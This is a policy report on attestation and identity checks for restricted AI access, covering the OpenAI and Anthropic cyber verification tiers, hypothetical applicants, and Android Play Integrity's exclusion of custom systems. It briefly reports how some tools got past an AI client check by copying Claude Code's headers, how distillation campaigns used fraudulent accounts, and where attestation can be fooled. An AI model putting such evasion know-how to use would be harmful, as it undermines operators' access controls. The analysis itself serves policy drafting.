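# Attestation and identity checks on AI use: who is shut out, and which exemptions work

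## How attestation works and what it can prove

Attestation is a check in which a device, program or hardware key sends signed evidence about its own state or make to a remote party, called the verifier, which decides what to allow. Phones, copy-protected media and personal computers have used such checks for years, and in 2026 AI companies began to require verified identities and attested hardware keys for their least restricted models. People who modify, test or audit systems often fail these checks because of how they work.

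This section uses the hypothetical example of a company that hosts an AI model and wants it to answer only the company's own, unmodified client program. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* sets similar terms. It forbids businesses that host Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, from modifying it. It also reserves subscription sign-in for Anthropic's own applications and requires developers of other software to use API keys, which give programs metered access to the model. These are contractual restrictions, whereas the company in the example wants technical proof that the client program is its own and unmodified.

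### One exchange, step by step

At the factory, the manufacturer places a private signing key inside a protected component of the device and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The key and its component are the root of trust, because all the other evidence depends on them, and the verifier has to accept them on the manufacturer's word. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 reference architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that in many cases the device's owner must not be able to extract this key, because anyone who holds it can forge evidence. They give the user of a mobile phone as an example, so on consumer devices the design treats the owner as a possible adversary.

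The exchange itself has six steps.

1. The client contacts the company's server. The server replies with a nonce, a fresh random number that it uses only once.
2. The device measures the client by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the program's contents.
3. The protected component signs the nonce and the measurement together, and the device sends the result to the server.
4. The server checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which it already holds a copy.
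5. The server confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier exchange.
6. The server compares the measurement with its list of accepted states and then answers the request or refuses it.

A verifier that skips one of the last three steps loses most of the protection. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness of this kind at the fifth step in open-source verifier software.

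The measurement is unforgiving by design. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's server processors compute it for a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The processor loads the initial memory page by page and updates a running digest *d* each time:

*d*ᵢ = SHA-384(*d*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest includes the one before it, so changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value.

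Other systems identify a program by its signer. In Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server receives a hash of the app's identifier, which includes the developer's team number, along with the app's version and the channel that distributed it. Someone who modifies the app has to sign it again under another identity, which then appears in the evidence. AMD's design similarly lets a verifier accept anything that the holder of a particular key has authorised. A requirement that lists hashes needs a new entry for every build, whereas one that lists signers can cover future builds.

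### Four questions behind a refusal

"It failed attestation" can describe several different events. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know whether the evidence is authentic, what it describes, which states the policy accepts, and what happens after a failure.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that the verifier validates the signature to establish that the evidence is authentic, and appraises the contents separately. A forger fails the signature check, but so does an honest person whose device has no certified key or whose key the manufacturer has revoked.

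The evidence also describes the program that is running. Suppose a researcher adds a logging function to the company's client and runs it on an ordinary laptop. The evidence is authentic, and it accurately describes a modified client. The researcher cannot sign a different description, because the part of the device that takes the measurement is separate from the part being measured. The description may also cover more than the program. On a Mac, it includes whether System Integrity Protection, which blocks unauthorised code and guards system files, was on, according to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026).

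The company's policy excludes the researcher. Its list contains only the published client, and the company could add the researcher's build tomorrow without changing the cryptography. *RFC 9334* refers to systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) notes that two appraisers may reach different decisions on the same evidence. Apple's validation categories distinguish App Store apps, trial versions, builds signed for development and several other kinds. Each can have a valid signature, and the server's operator chooses which to admit. Guidelines from BMI, Germany's interior ministry, require particular verdicts from Google's Play Integrity service on Android phones, but also mention another form of evidence that could support systems without Google's services.

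For people with genuine, working hardware, exclusion is mostly a policy decision, though the operator does not always make it alone. Apple instructs servers to trust a Mac's attested key only if one field has the exact value that indicates System Integrity Protection and full security mode are both on. An operator who follows these instructions adopts Apple's policy, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. A policy can also be narrower than a list of products. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that hold the keys of individual devices and trust only those.

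What happens after a failed check is also a separate decision. *RFC 9334* mentions reduced access, removal from service and a flag for repair. Apple advises developers to allow limited access with closer monitoring, and to avoid blocking a user without a comprehensive risk assessment. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* describes a case from January 2026. OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, had posed as Claude Code by sending the same identifying headers, which any program can copy. Anthropic began to refuse such tools. Its abuse filters also automatically banned some users' accounts, an error that the company was reversing. Metered API access stayed open, as it did in April, when Anthropic stopped subscriptions from powering outside agent tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). So after the same kind of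 failure, most users lost a cheap flat rate, while a few temporarily lost their accounts.

### What a pass does not prove

A pass shows that genuine hardware launched a known piece of software. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "identity, not behavior". If the approved client contains a back door, the device will still report the approved measurement. On AMD's system, the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. It does not cover code the machine downloads later or detect a break-in after the report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using attestation to show which model and scoring rules processed an application, but adds that it does not certify a good decision.

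The evidence also contains nothing about the user's purpose. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack through the unmodified client passes, while the researcher with the logging function, who wants to study how the model refuses such requests, fails. An operator who treats a modified client as a sign of bad intent is making an inference that the attestation does not support.

Capable attackers can sometimes pass too. Apple warns that a compromised device may act as a broker, producing valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. To counter this, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys that an app has attested on one device over the past 30 days. Reinstalling the app also raises the count, and Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* says that nobody can detect fraud with absolute certainty. The root of trust can also fail. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted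 the root secret from an early generation of AMD's SEV-SNP processors by chaining firmware flaws, which was enough to forge reports on the affected chips. AMD's design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip. That may be reasonable for a commercial data centre, but it is a much weaker assumption in the running example, where the laptop belongs to the person being checked.

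### Checks that resemble attestation

Several other mechanisms turn up in the same policy documents, sometimes under the same name.

| Mechanism | What it examines | Who acts on the result | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | State or make of a device, program or key | A remote verifier | The server refuses a modified client |
| Secure boot | Signatures on start-up software | The machine itself | The laptop will not start an unsigned operating system |
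| Digital rights management (DRM) | Whether this user or device may open the content | Whoever controls the decryption key | The company ships an encrypted model and withholds the key |
| Identity check | Who a person is | The service, or a firm it hires | The company asks for a passport |
| Signed statement | Nothing technical; a person gives their word | Whoever relies on the statement | A user promises to use the model only for research |

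Attestation can be combined with secure boot and DRM. A device can attest that secure boot was on, and a DRM system can require attestation before releasing a decryption key. *RFC 9334* describes a use case in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device attests, to hide the model from attackers who may include the customer. Attestation by a hardware security key identifies the make of the key but not the person holding it.

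The last row causes the most confusion in drafting, because lawyers and compliance staff commonly use "attestation" to mean a signed statement. A person can make such a statement about a modified machine, and faces legal penalties for lying. But even an honest owner of that machine may be unable to pass attestation in the technical sense. A requirement should specify which sense applies.

### Why operators want the check

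Attestation addresses real problems for operators. Apple gives the examples of a modified quiz app that submits false answers and a game with an injected cheat menu. In both cases, the server has no other easy way to know whether the app still follows the rules. *RFC 9334* adds the example of banks and healthcare systems, which might refuse to exchange data with a machine in an unknown state. Device-bound keys also make a stolen password less useful, because the thief's machine will present a different key. However, a customer who has just reinstalled the app will also present a different key.

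Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development.

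It is less clear that a check on the client program would have stopped this. The traffic ran through the API and third-party cloud platforms, where customers normally write their own software. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and similar signals. Requiring an attested client can secure one access route, but it does little for a route that has to accept every developer's program.

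Cost is another motive, though operators do not always cite it first. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the company imposed the January block because outside tools introduced bugs and odd usage patterns that it could not diagnose. Developers pointed instead to the gap between a flat subscription and metered prices. By April, Anthropic's Boris Cherny was citing capacity, and Axios quoted him as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". A drafter should find out which motive an operator has, because a cost problem is simpler to solve than cheating or dangerous misuse. The operator can set a price or a usage limit without blocking modified clients.

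### Whose work falls off the list

Four groups often come up in disputes over these checks. Tinkerers modify devices or programs they own, without an institution behind them. Independent researchers study a system without being employed or commissioned by its maker. Red-teamers attack a system with good intent, to find its weaknesses. Auditors are outside people or organizations that check a maker's claims and report on them. One person may belong to more than one group.

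The work of tinkerers, independent researchers and red-teamers alters what attestation measures. A tinkerer who changes a line of the client so that it runs on an unsupported machine also changes its hash. An independent researcher who needs to send ten thousand prompts writes a script, and so is not running the client at all. When a red-teamer attaches a debugger on AMD's system, a debugging flag appears in the signed report, and verifiers of production machines should reject any report that contains it.

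An auditor can fail attestation without changing any code. If they rebuild the client from its source code to check that the published program matches, the two measurements may still differ. Asad and colleagues explain that this can happen when the compiler's output varies between runs, the build instructions leave a component's version open, or the file contains a timestamp. Some audits avoid the problem by running inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can attest which code runs there, but someone must approve the auditor's code beforehand. That suits a planned test better than open-ended research, which produces states that nobody could have listed in advance.

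Operators could admit these groups on other grounds, such as identity or affiliation, but fraudsters have used that route too. When Anthropic strengthened its verification in February 2026, it said people most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through the pathways for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

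## What AI companies check before granting restricted capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how much their ordinary models help with cybersecurity, because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it. Both companies run trusted-access programmes that give verified users a model that refuses fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use them to review code, patch known problems or sort security alerts. Someone who analyses malware, or who tests whether an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works, may need approval.

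### From invitations to applications

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification, which asks developers for government ID before they can use certain models through its API. It later created Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work. Anthropic started by inviting selected organisations to use its unreleased Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

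That spring, Anthropic also opened a simpler route, the *Cyber Use Case* form, for people whose legitimate work its ordinary models blocked. Organisations with zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers, were not eligible. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing the two companies as a "new power center in cybersecurity" because they helped decide which defenders got the strongest tools.

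Both programmes then added tiers. In August, OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, whose members can also do offensive work, as The Stack reported. Anthropic introduced three tiers on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

The rules have kept changing. In August OpenAI gave individual users until 1 September to register a hardware security key, and allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It later moved the deadline to 1 October and began offering some applicants another attempt. The requirements below date from late November and early December 2026, and anyone who copies them into a policy should include that date.

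### OpenAI Daybreak, step by step

An individual can apply only for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI describes the application roughly as follows.

1. The applicant takes out an eligible paid ChatGPT plan and opens a setup checklist.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security and register two sign-in methods. At least one must work across devices, and at least one must be a physical FIDO2 key.
3. They save a set of recovery keys and sign in again. OpenAI disables passwords, codes sent by text or email, and account recovery by email.
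4. They prove their identity with an original government ID and, if asked, a selfie.
5. They choose which hardware key to use for Daybreak, which is a separate step from registering it for sign-in.
6. They check the result. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

Because of this order, applicants must pay for a plan and get a key before they learn whether OpenAI accepts their ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that an outside firm, Persona, conducts the identity check, and that OpenAI considers "additional trust signals such as device health". OpenAI's instructions to applicants do not define a healthy device, so someone who has installed a custom operating system on their phone cannot tell whether it will count against them.

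OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security for people such as journalists and political dissidents, and warned that the extra protection gave users more responsibility for account recovery. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, using a valid recovery key starts a 48-hour wait, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Individual Daybreak users must use the setting, which is optional for ordinary users. If they turn it off or no longer have a qualifying key registered, they can lose access to Daybreak and must repeat the identity check to reapply.

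Any employee can start an organisation's application, but an enterprise administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the work it plans to do. The hardware-key rule for individuals does not apply to organisations, which have separate onboarding requirements.

### Why a phone passkey fails

A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. For Daybreak, OpenAI wants at least one passkey on a physical device with current certification under FIDO2, an open standard for this kind of sign-in. That passkey must be impossible to copy, sync or back up, and OpenAI must be able to verify signed information about the device's model when the user registers it.

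This is the attestation step, and the website is the verifier. The hardware key creates a new pair of keys for that website, and the signed evidence covers the new public key and a number identifying the hardware key's model. Some browsers first ask the user for permission to share this evidence, and OpenAI cannot complete the check if the user refuses. At later sign-ins, the hardware key normally proves only that it still holds the private key.

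Phones often copy passkeys to the owner's other devices through a cloud account, which breaks the rule against syncing. A passkey that never leaves the phone also fails, because OpenAI excludes every passkey saved on a phone or computer or in a password manager. The owner can still use it as the second sign-in method alongside a physical key.

Two physical keys, the TrustKey T110 and T120, are also ineligible. OpenAI gives no reason, so owners cannot tell whether the keys' certification falls short of its standard, OpenAI cannot verify their signed statements, or it rejected the models on other grounds. Owners may be surprised, because OpenAI advertises Advanced Account Security as compatible with any FIDO key. A homemade security key built from an open design would also be ineligible because it lacks certification, however well it protects its secret.

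### What Daybreak Blue leaves out

Passing all these checks does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. According to the table OpenAI published at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They also get them on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, unless they work in a workspace or API organisation approved for Red.

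OpenAI's specialised cyber models require Red, which individuals cannot apply for, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have access as an exception. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users must also turn it on before making a request.

Applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

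That rule is hard to defend when OpenAI makes the mistake. While correcting a technical issue in its verification process, the company removed access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and said the error was its own, but told the affected users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. It did not say how many accounts it had removed. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing Blue a day after the welcome email, and another reports that the system still listed their account as eligible. These posts fit OpenAI's explanation but do not show that the same fault was responsible.

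### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at every tier. The tiers differ in what work the models will do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
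| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Verified identity or business, description of work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

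Anthropic also uses Persona for identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not student cards, photocopies or digital IDs. Users who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to review their case.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team must show that its employer has a security programme, such as with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a bug bounty programme that pays people for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A testing firm needs only one strong proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.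 A smaller firm without such a proof must meet four conditions, which the two-person firm below illustrates.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An organisation that runs a power grid qualifies only if it needs to carry out authorised attacks on that grid.

AI companies can refuse even a well-documented organisation. In October, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

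Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

In Claude Console, where organisations manage API access, every administrator takes up a Red Team or Specialized seat. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

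From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, meaning a second sign-in factor that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. It will also stop accepting API keys, which until then must expire within seven days. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets a program sign in with short-lived credentials from an identity provider. This suits a company with cloud administrators better than an individual running a script at home, and Anthropic does not explain how individuals should make the change. Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access are inconsistent, because applicants must declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console setup requires them to turn API keys off.

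Approval changes only the cyber safeguards. A researcher who wants to study how Claude refuses questions about biology would have to look instead to the separate programmes for AI safety research.

### Five applicants

The following applicants are hypothetical. Each one has a legitimate reason to ask for help that the ordinary models refuse.

The first is a salaried tester on a bank's in-house red team, who signs in to ChatGPT through the bank. The individual route to Daybreak fails at step 2 because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts, so the bank has to apply instead. If OpenAI approves the bank for Red, an owner of the bank's workspace or API organisation must still enable access for the tester. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an API arrangement in which approved users use a key from one internal project. For Anthropic's Red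 Team Access, the tester must be on the team that the bank named in its application. The tester passes both schemes if the employer cooperates, but otherwise cannot reach the higher tiers.

Anthropic's small-firm route asks for a business registration at least one year old, public information about the firm's services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. In a two-person testing firm, both partners therefore need a certification, and a firm founded ten months ago fails even if both are certified. A recent CVE credit would exempt the firm from all four conditions, but only if it names the firm rather than one of the partners.

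The partners must also declare that they use company-controlled devices and have done background checks. Even after approval, they cannot use Claude for a client's systems until Anthropic approves that service separately, which takes about another week. Until they qualify for Red Team Access, they can use Defense Access.

OpenAI publishes no minimum size or age for firms that want Red, so the outcome of an application is uncertain. It allows tests on others' systems if the tester has explicit permission, but describes Daybreak as for internal use only. A firm that tests clients' systems should ask OpenAI which rule applies. Individual applications can fail too. If the firm has claimed its internet domain, accounts on that domain cannot turn on Advanced Account Security. A partner who has already shown a passport to verify the firm may also be unable to verify a personal account.

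An unaffiliated bug hunter with a passport from a supported country can pass every individual check at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies' access tiers differ in which models they cover. OpenAI reduces refusals for this person only on its older or smaller models. Anthropic offers its strongest models and counts independent bug bounty research as permitted internal use, though subscribers to its cheaper Pro plan must buy usage credits to use Mythos.

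Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. Anthropic does not say exactly where checking becomes exploit development, which matters to bug bounty researchers because bounty programmes often ask for a working demonstration. Registering a one-person company would not help a solo researcher much, because the small-firm route requires two certified testers.

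A pseudonymous maintainer of a widely used open-source library who refuses to show ID fails at step 4 of OpenAI's process and at the identity check for Defense Access. If they agree to show it, they can remain pseudonymous in public, but the verifier will know who they are. Persona holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic, which can view the records when needed and must respond to valid legal demands. That may be too great a risk for someone who uses a pseudonym to hide from a government.

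Anthropic also advises applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person being verified. All of this maintainer's public work is under the pseudonym, and Anthropic does not explain how to link a pseudonym to a verified identity. Defense Access formally requires only an identity check, a description of work and acceptance of the terms, so the mismatch may delay the application without causing its rejection.

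Maintainers may be able to benefit without direct access. In October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. Maintainers would receive the results but could not direct the model. The announcement does not say whether a project can join under a pseudonym. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers to seek subsidised use, but warns that expressing interest does not guarantee access to a model.

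The last applicant is a student in a country that OpenAI does not support. OpenAI will not approve the application. The eligibility page might reject the account immediately, or the student might find out only at the ID check, after buying a plan and a hardware key. A 17-year-old would be rejected in any country, but an older student who has moved to a supported country might be able to use a residence permit, which OpenAI lists among the accepted documents. However, OpenAI also says that the ID must come from "your country's government", and does not say whether that means the country of citizenship or of residence.

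Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but does not list the exceptions. If it does not offer paid accounts where the student lives, the student cannot apply. Otherwise the result is uncertain, because Anthropic describes its concern about legal environments in relation to organisations and does not say whether it extends to individuals. The student's university could apply as an organisation and include the student, if it were willing to take responsibility for the access.

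### What the companies verify and what they take on trust

Both companies combine technical evidence with documents and promises. When Anthropic asks organisations to "attest" to their security controls, it wants a declaration, not technical evidence.

| What the company wants to know | How it finds out | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make of an individual's hardware key (OpenAI) | Signed statement when the user registers the key | Cryptographic attestation |
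| Whether the same key is present at a later sign-in | Signature with the key's private key | Cryptographic proof of possession |
| Who the applicant is | Persona examines an ID and, if asked, a selfie | Document check |
| Whether a firm is established | Registries, certificates, CVE credits | Document check |
| Whether the applicant runs a linked cloud account (Anthropic) | The applicant runs a command in that account | Technical test |
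| Whether an organisation uses controlled devices and background checks (Anthropic) | The organisation says so | Declaration |
| What the work is for, and who authorised it | The applicant describes it | Declaration, sometimes with supporting documents |

Cryptographic attestation confirms only the make of the hardware key, which cannot show whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. Biometric Update distinguishes identity proofing, which links a real person to the account, from the passkey, which protects the account afterwards.

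The protection is also incomplete. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that automated programs cannot touch a physical key for every request. Requiring a touch each time would therefore break automation, but without that requirement an attacker can steal a session after the user has signed in. OpenAI shortens sessions under Advanced Account Security, which limits the damage without removing the risk. Anthropic's ban on long-lived API keys also responds to the problem of stolen credentials, and does not depend on the make of anyone's security key.

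The declarations address the risk of misuse more directly, but they are easier to fake. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every tier, but a careful attacker won't state it. The company therefore relies partly on monitoring users after granting them access, which is why it requires data retention. That monitoring may be a bigger obstacle than the identity check for an honest researcher who has promised confidentiality to a client or source.

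## How to find out who fails a check: evidence from Android phones

Anyone who drafts an attestation requirement needs to know who will fail it, and whether they will fail because of the problem the check is meant to catch. Android phones provide the best evidence, because developers have built Google's checks into thousands of apps and owners of modified phones have recorded many of the refusals.

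Google's first such service, SafetyNet, dates from 2017. *SafetyNet attestation, a building block for anti-abuse* (Basu, Benko and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a way for developers to check remotely whether a device was a genuine Android device. SafetyNet had a strict check and a looser one, and devices running custom operating systems (those an owner installs in place of the manufacturer's) could still pass the looser one. Google introduced a successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025.

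### How Play Integrity produces a refusal

When an app requests a verdict on a phone, Google's software on the phone gathers evidence and sends it to Google's servers. The servers return the verdict in a signed and encrypted token, which the app passes to its own server. The app's operator sees Google's conclusion about the phone but not the measurements behind it.

The token covers the app, the user's Google Play licence for it, and the device. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, part of Google's documentation for app makers, defines the three device verdicts below. They refer to the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system at start-up.

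| Verdict | What the phone needs on Android 13 or later | Recent security update needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Physical hardware with a working attestation key; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system uncertified | No |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified | No |
| Strong | Everything in the device verdict, plus updates from the past year for all parts of the system | Yes, but not on Android 12 or older |

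Developers receive only the device verdict by default. They can opt in to the other two, but on Android 13 or later these are available only if Google Play installed or updated the app. With the default settings, neither an emulator (a phone simulated on a computer) nor a fully updated phone with a custom system gets a device verdict. An operator who wants to keep out emulators may not realise that the same rule also keeps out real phones with custom systems.

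In May 2025, Google made all three verdicts depend on evidence from the phone's hardware on Android 13 or later. Until then, only the strong verdict had required it, according to Android Authority's *Google Play's latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025), and many owners of modified phones had found ways to pass the device check. Google told developers that they didn't need to do anything for the change, so an app could start refusing customers even though its developer had changed nothing.

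Google estimated that the hardware requirement would remove about 0.4% of device verdicts. The new rule on updates reduced strong verdicts by about 14.5%. Every phone with a strong verdict must also meet the device standard, so most of the phones that lost the strong verdict were probably ordinary ones with old software. Google published sample code for developers who wanted to keep the earlier standard.

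The change also affected people for reasons unrelated to the state of their phones. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* lists company-managed phones enrolled by QR code, NFC or Google's zero-touch system among the affected devices. Google expected licence verdicts to fall by about 2.5% because they now require Google Play to have installed or updated the app.

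Google lets developers decide whether to block users based on these verdicts, and suggests milder responses, such as asking for more verification or placing less trusted devices together on one game server. Developers often block users anyway, sometimes from only one function. For example, users of the Dutch ASN Bank's app report that it still opens on GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system based on Android, but intermittently blocks payments through Wero, a European payment service.

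### GrapheneOS's complaint

GrapheneOS runs mainly on Google's Pixel phones. Unlike many modified phones, a phone running GrapheneOS can keep its bootloader locked and check at start-up that nobody has altered the system. It gets the basic verdict but not the device verdict, because Google has not certified GrapheneOS.

GrapheneOS's developers argue that the rule behind Google Wallet's contactless payments has nothing to do with security. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, quotes them as calling it a "phony security check". They say it accepts phones that have gone more than ten years without security updates, is easy for attackers to get around, and rejects a system "drastically more secure" than any Google permits. In their view, GrapheneOS fails only because it does not license Google Mobile Services, the package of Google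 apps and services that comes with certified phones.

Google's documentation supports the central point about updates. The device verdict has no update requirement on any version of Android, and the strong verdict has none on Android 12 or older. Play Integrity accepts requests from phones running Android versions as old as 4.4, which came out in 2013, so the claim about ten years is plausible for the device verdict. It is less plausible for the strong verdict, because manufacturers only had to include hardware attestation in phones that launched with Android 8 or later.

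Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues tested three unmodified phones in a laboratory in 2025 for *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android*. The phone with the oldest version, Android 11, received the strong verdict, while the phones with Android 13 and 15 received only the device verdict. The researchers did not report when each phone was last updated, so the cause could be either the update rule or a difference in hardware.

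The claim that GrapheneOS is more secure than every certified system is harder to check, and Google's documentation neither confirms nor refutes it. But the complaint does not depend on that claim. If the check is meant to keep out phones with known security holes, its rejection of an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone is enough to show that it sorts phones by the wrong property.

| | Google-certified system | Uncertified system with a locked bootloader |
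|---|---|---|
| Updated in the past year | Passes | Fails: wrongful exclusion |
| Not updated in the past year | Gets the device verdict, and can get the strong verdict on Android 12 or older: wrongful admission | Fails, as intended |

An operator with a different purpose would need a different table. To stop automated accounts, for example, an operator would need rows that separate phones in ordinary use from phones run in bulk. Excluding GrapheneOS users would still be wrongful, but admitting an old certified phone in ordinary use no longer would be.

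Google relies on certification because a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and comes with Google's malware scanner. Google says it cannot give such assurances about an uncertified phone, or rule out that the phone is acting as a proxy for an emulator. It said the 2025 change would make verdicts harder to fake, faster and more private, because its servers now need about 90% fewer device signals for the default verdict. These are good reasons to use hardware evidence, but they do not explain why an operator should treat GrapheneOS as unknown when the same hardware can identify it.

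Google also says that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Android Developers' *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* repeats the figure without saying how Google compared the two groups. Companies that adopt Play Integrity tend to also use other defences, so the difference may not be due to the verdicts. The figure also doesn't measure how many legitimate users the apps turned away.

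### How many apps check, and how well

Early research suggested that few apps used these checks, and that those few used them badly. *SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) searched 163,773 popular Android apps and confirmed that 62 called SafetyNet. None used it entirely correctly. Thirty-two examined the result on the phone itself, where the person being checked could alter it, and 14 checked only when the app first launched. The automated test interacted with each app for about ten seconds, so it would have missed apps that check only at sign-in or before a payment.

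*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), the newest large count, examined 125,421 apps collected in April 2025. About 90% contained no trace of either SafetyNet or Play Integrity. About 9% of apps with at least a million downloads referred to Play Integrity, but only 2.5% of banking apps and 2% of government apps did. Three quarters of the banking apps with any trace of either service referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had already shut down. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either did not need SafetyNet for their main functions or let users through when it stopped working.

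These figures do not show how many people get refused, because a few large banks can affect more customers than hundreds of small apps, and an app may collect a verdict without acting on it. The researchers identified banking apps by the word "bank" in their technical names, and most of the government apps were American. They also collected the apps a month before Google's stricter verdicts became the default.

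MacDonald and Herwig examined the code of 7,334 apps with traces of Play Integrity and found 2,393 in which those traces came only from outside libraries. Google's Firebase Authentication, a ready-made sign-in service, was in more than half of the apps. Anyone auditing a company's apps may therefore find a device check that none of the company's own developers chose.

Many apps also look for signs of modification themselves, so removing Google's Play Integrity check from an app would not necessarily let modified phones in. *ARAP* (Suo, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found code for detecting root access, which gives the owner full control of the phone, in 32.8% of harmless apps from 2016 and 67.7% of those from 2023.

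### Which services refuse custom systems

Most of the evidence about individual services comes from users and customer support replies. PrivSec.dev's *Maintained Compatibility List for International Banking Apps* collects reports from GrapheneOS users. These reports help identify cases, but they cannot show how common refusals are. The GrapheneOS project itself describes app compatibility as "generally excellent", and some failures come from ordinary bugs that its security features expose.

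The known refusals cover a wide range of services. According to Android Authority, Google blocked RCS messages, the successor to SMS, on custom systems in 2024, supposedly to stop automated spam. GrapheneOS users also reported problems that year with Authy, an app for sign-in codes, after it began enforcing Play Integrity. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen told GrapheneOS owners in 2026 that its car-control app did not support custom systems because it relied on "certified Android standards".

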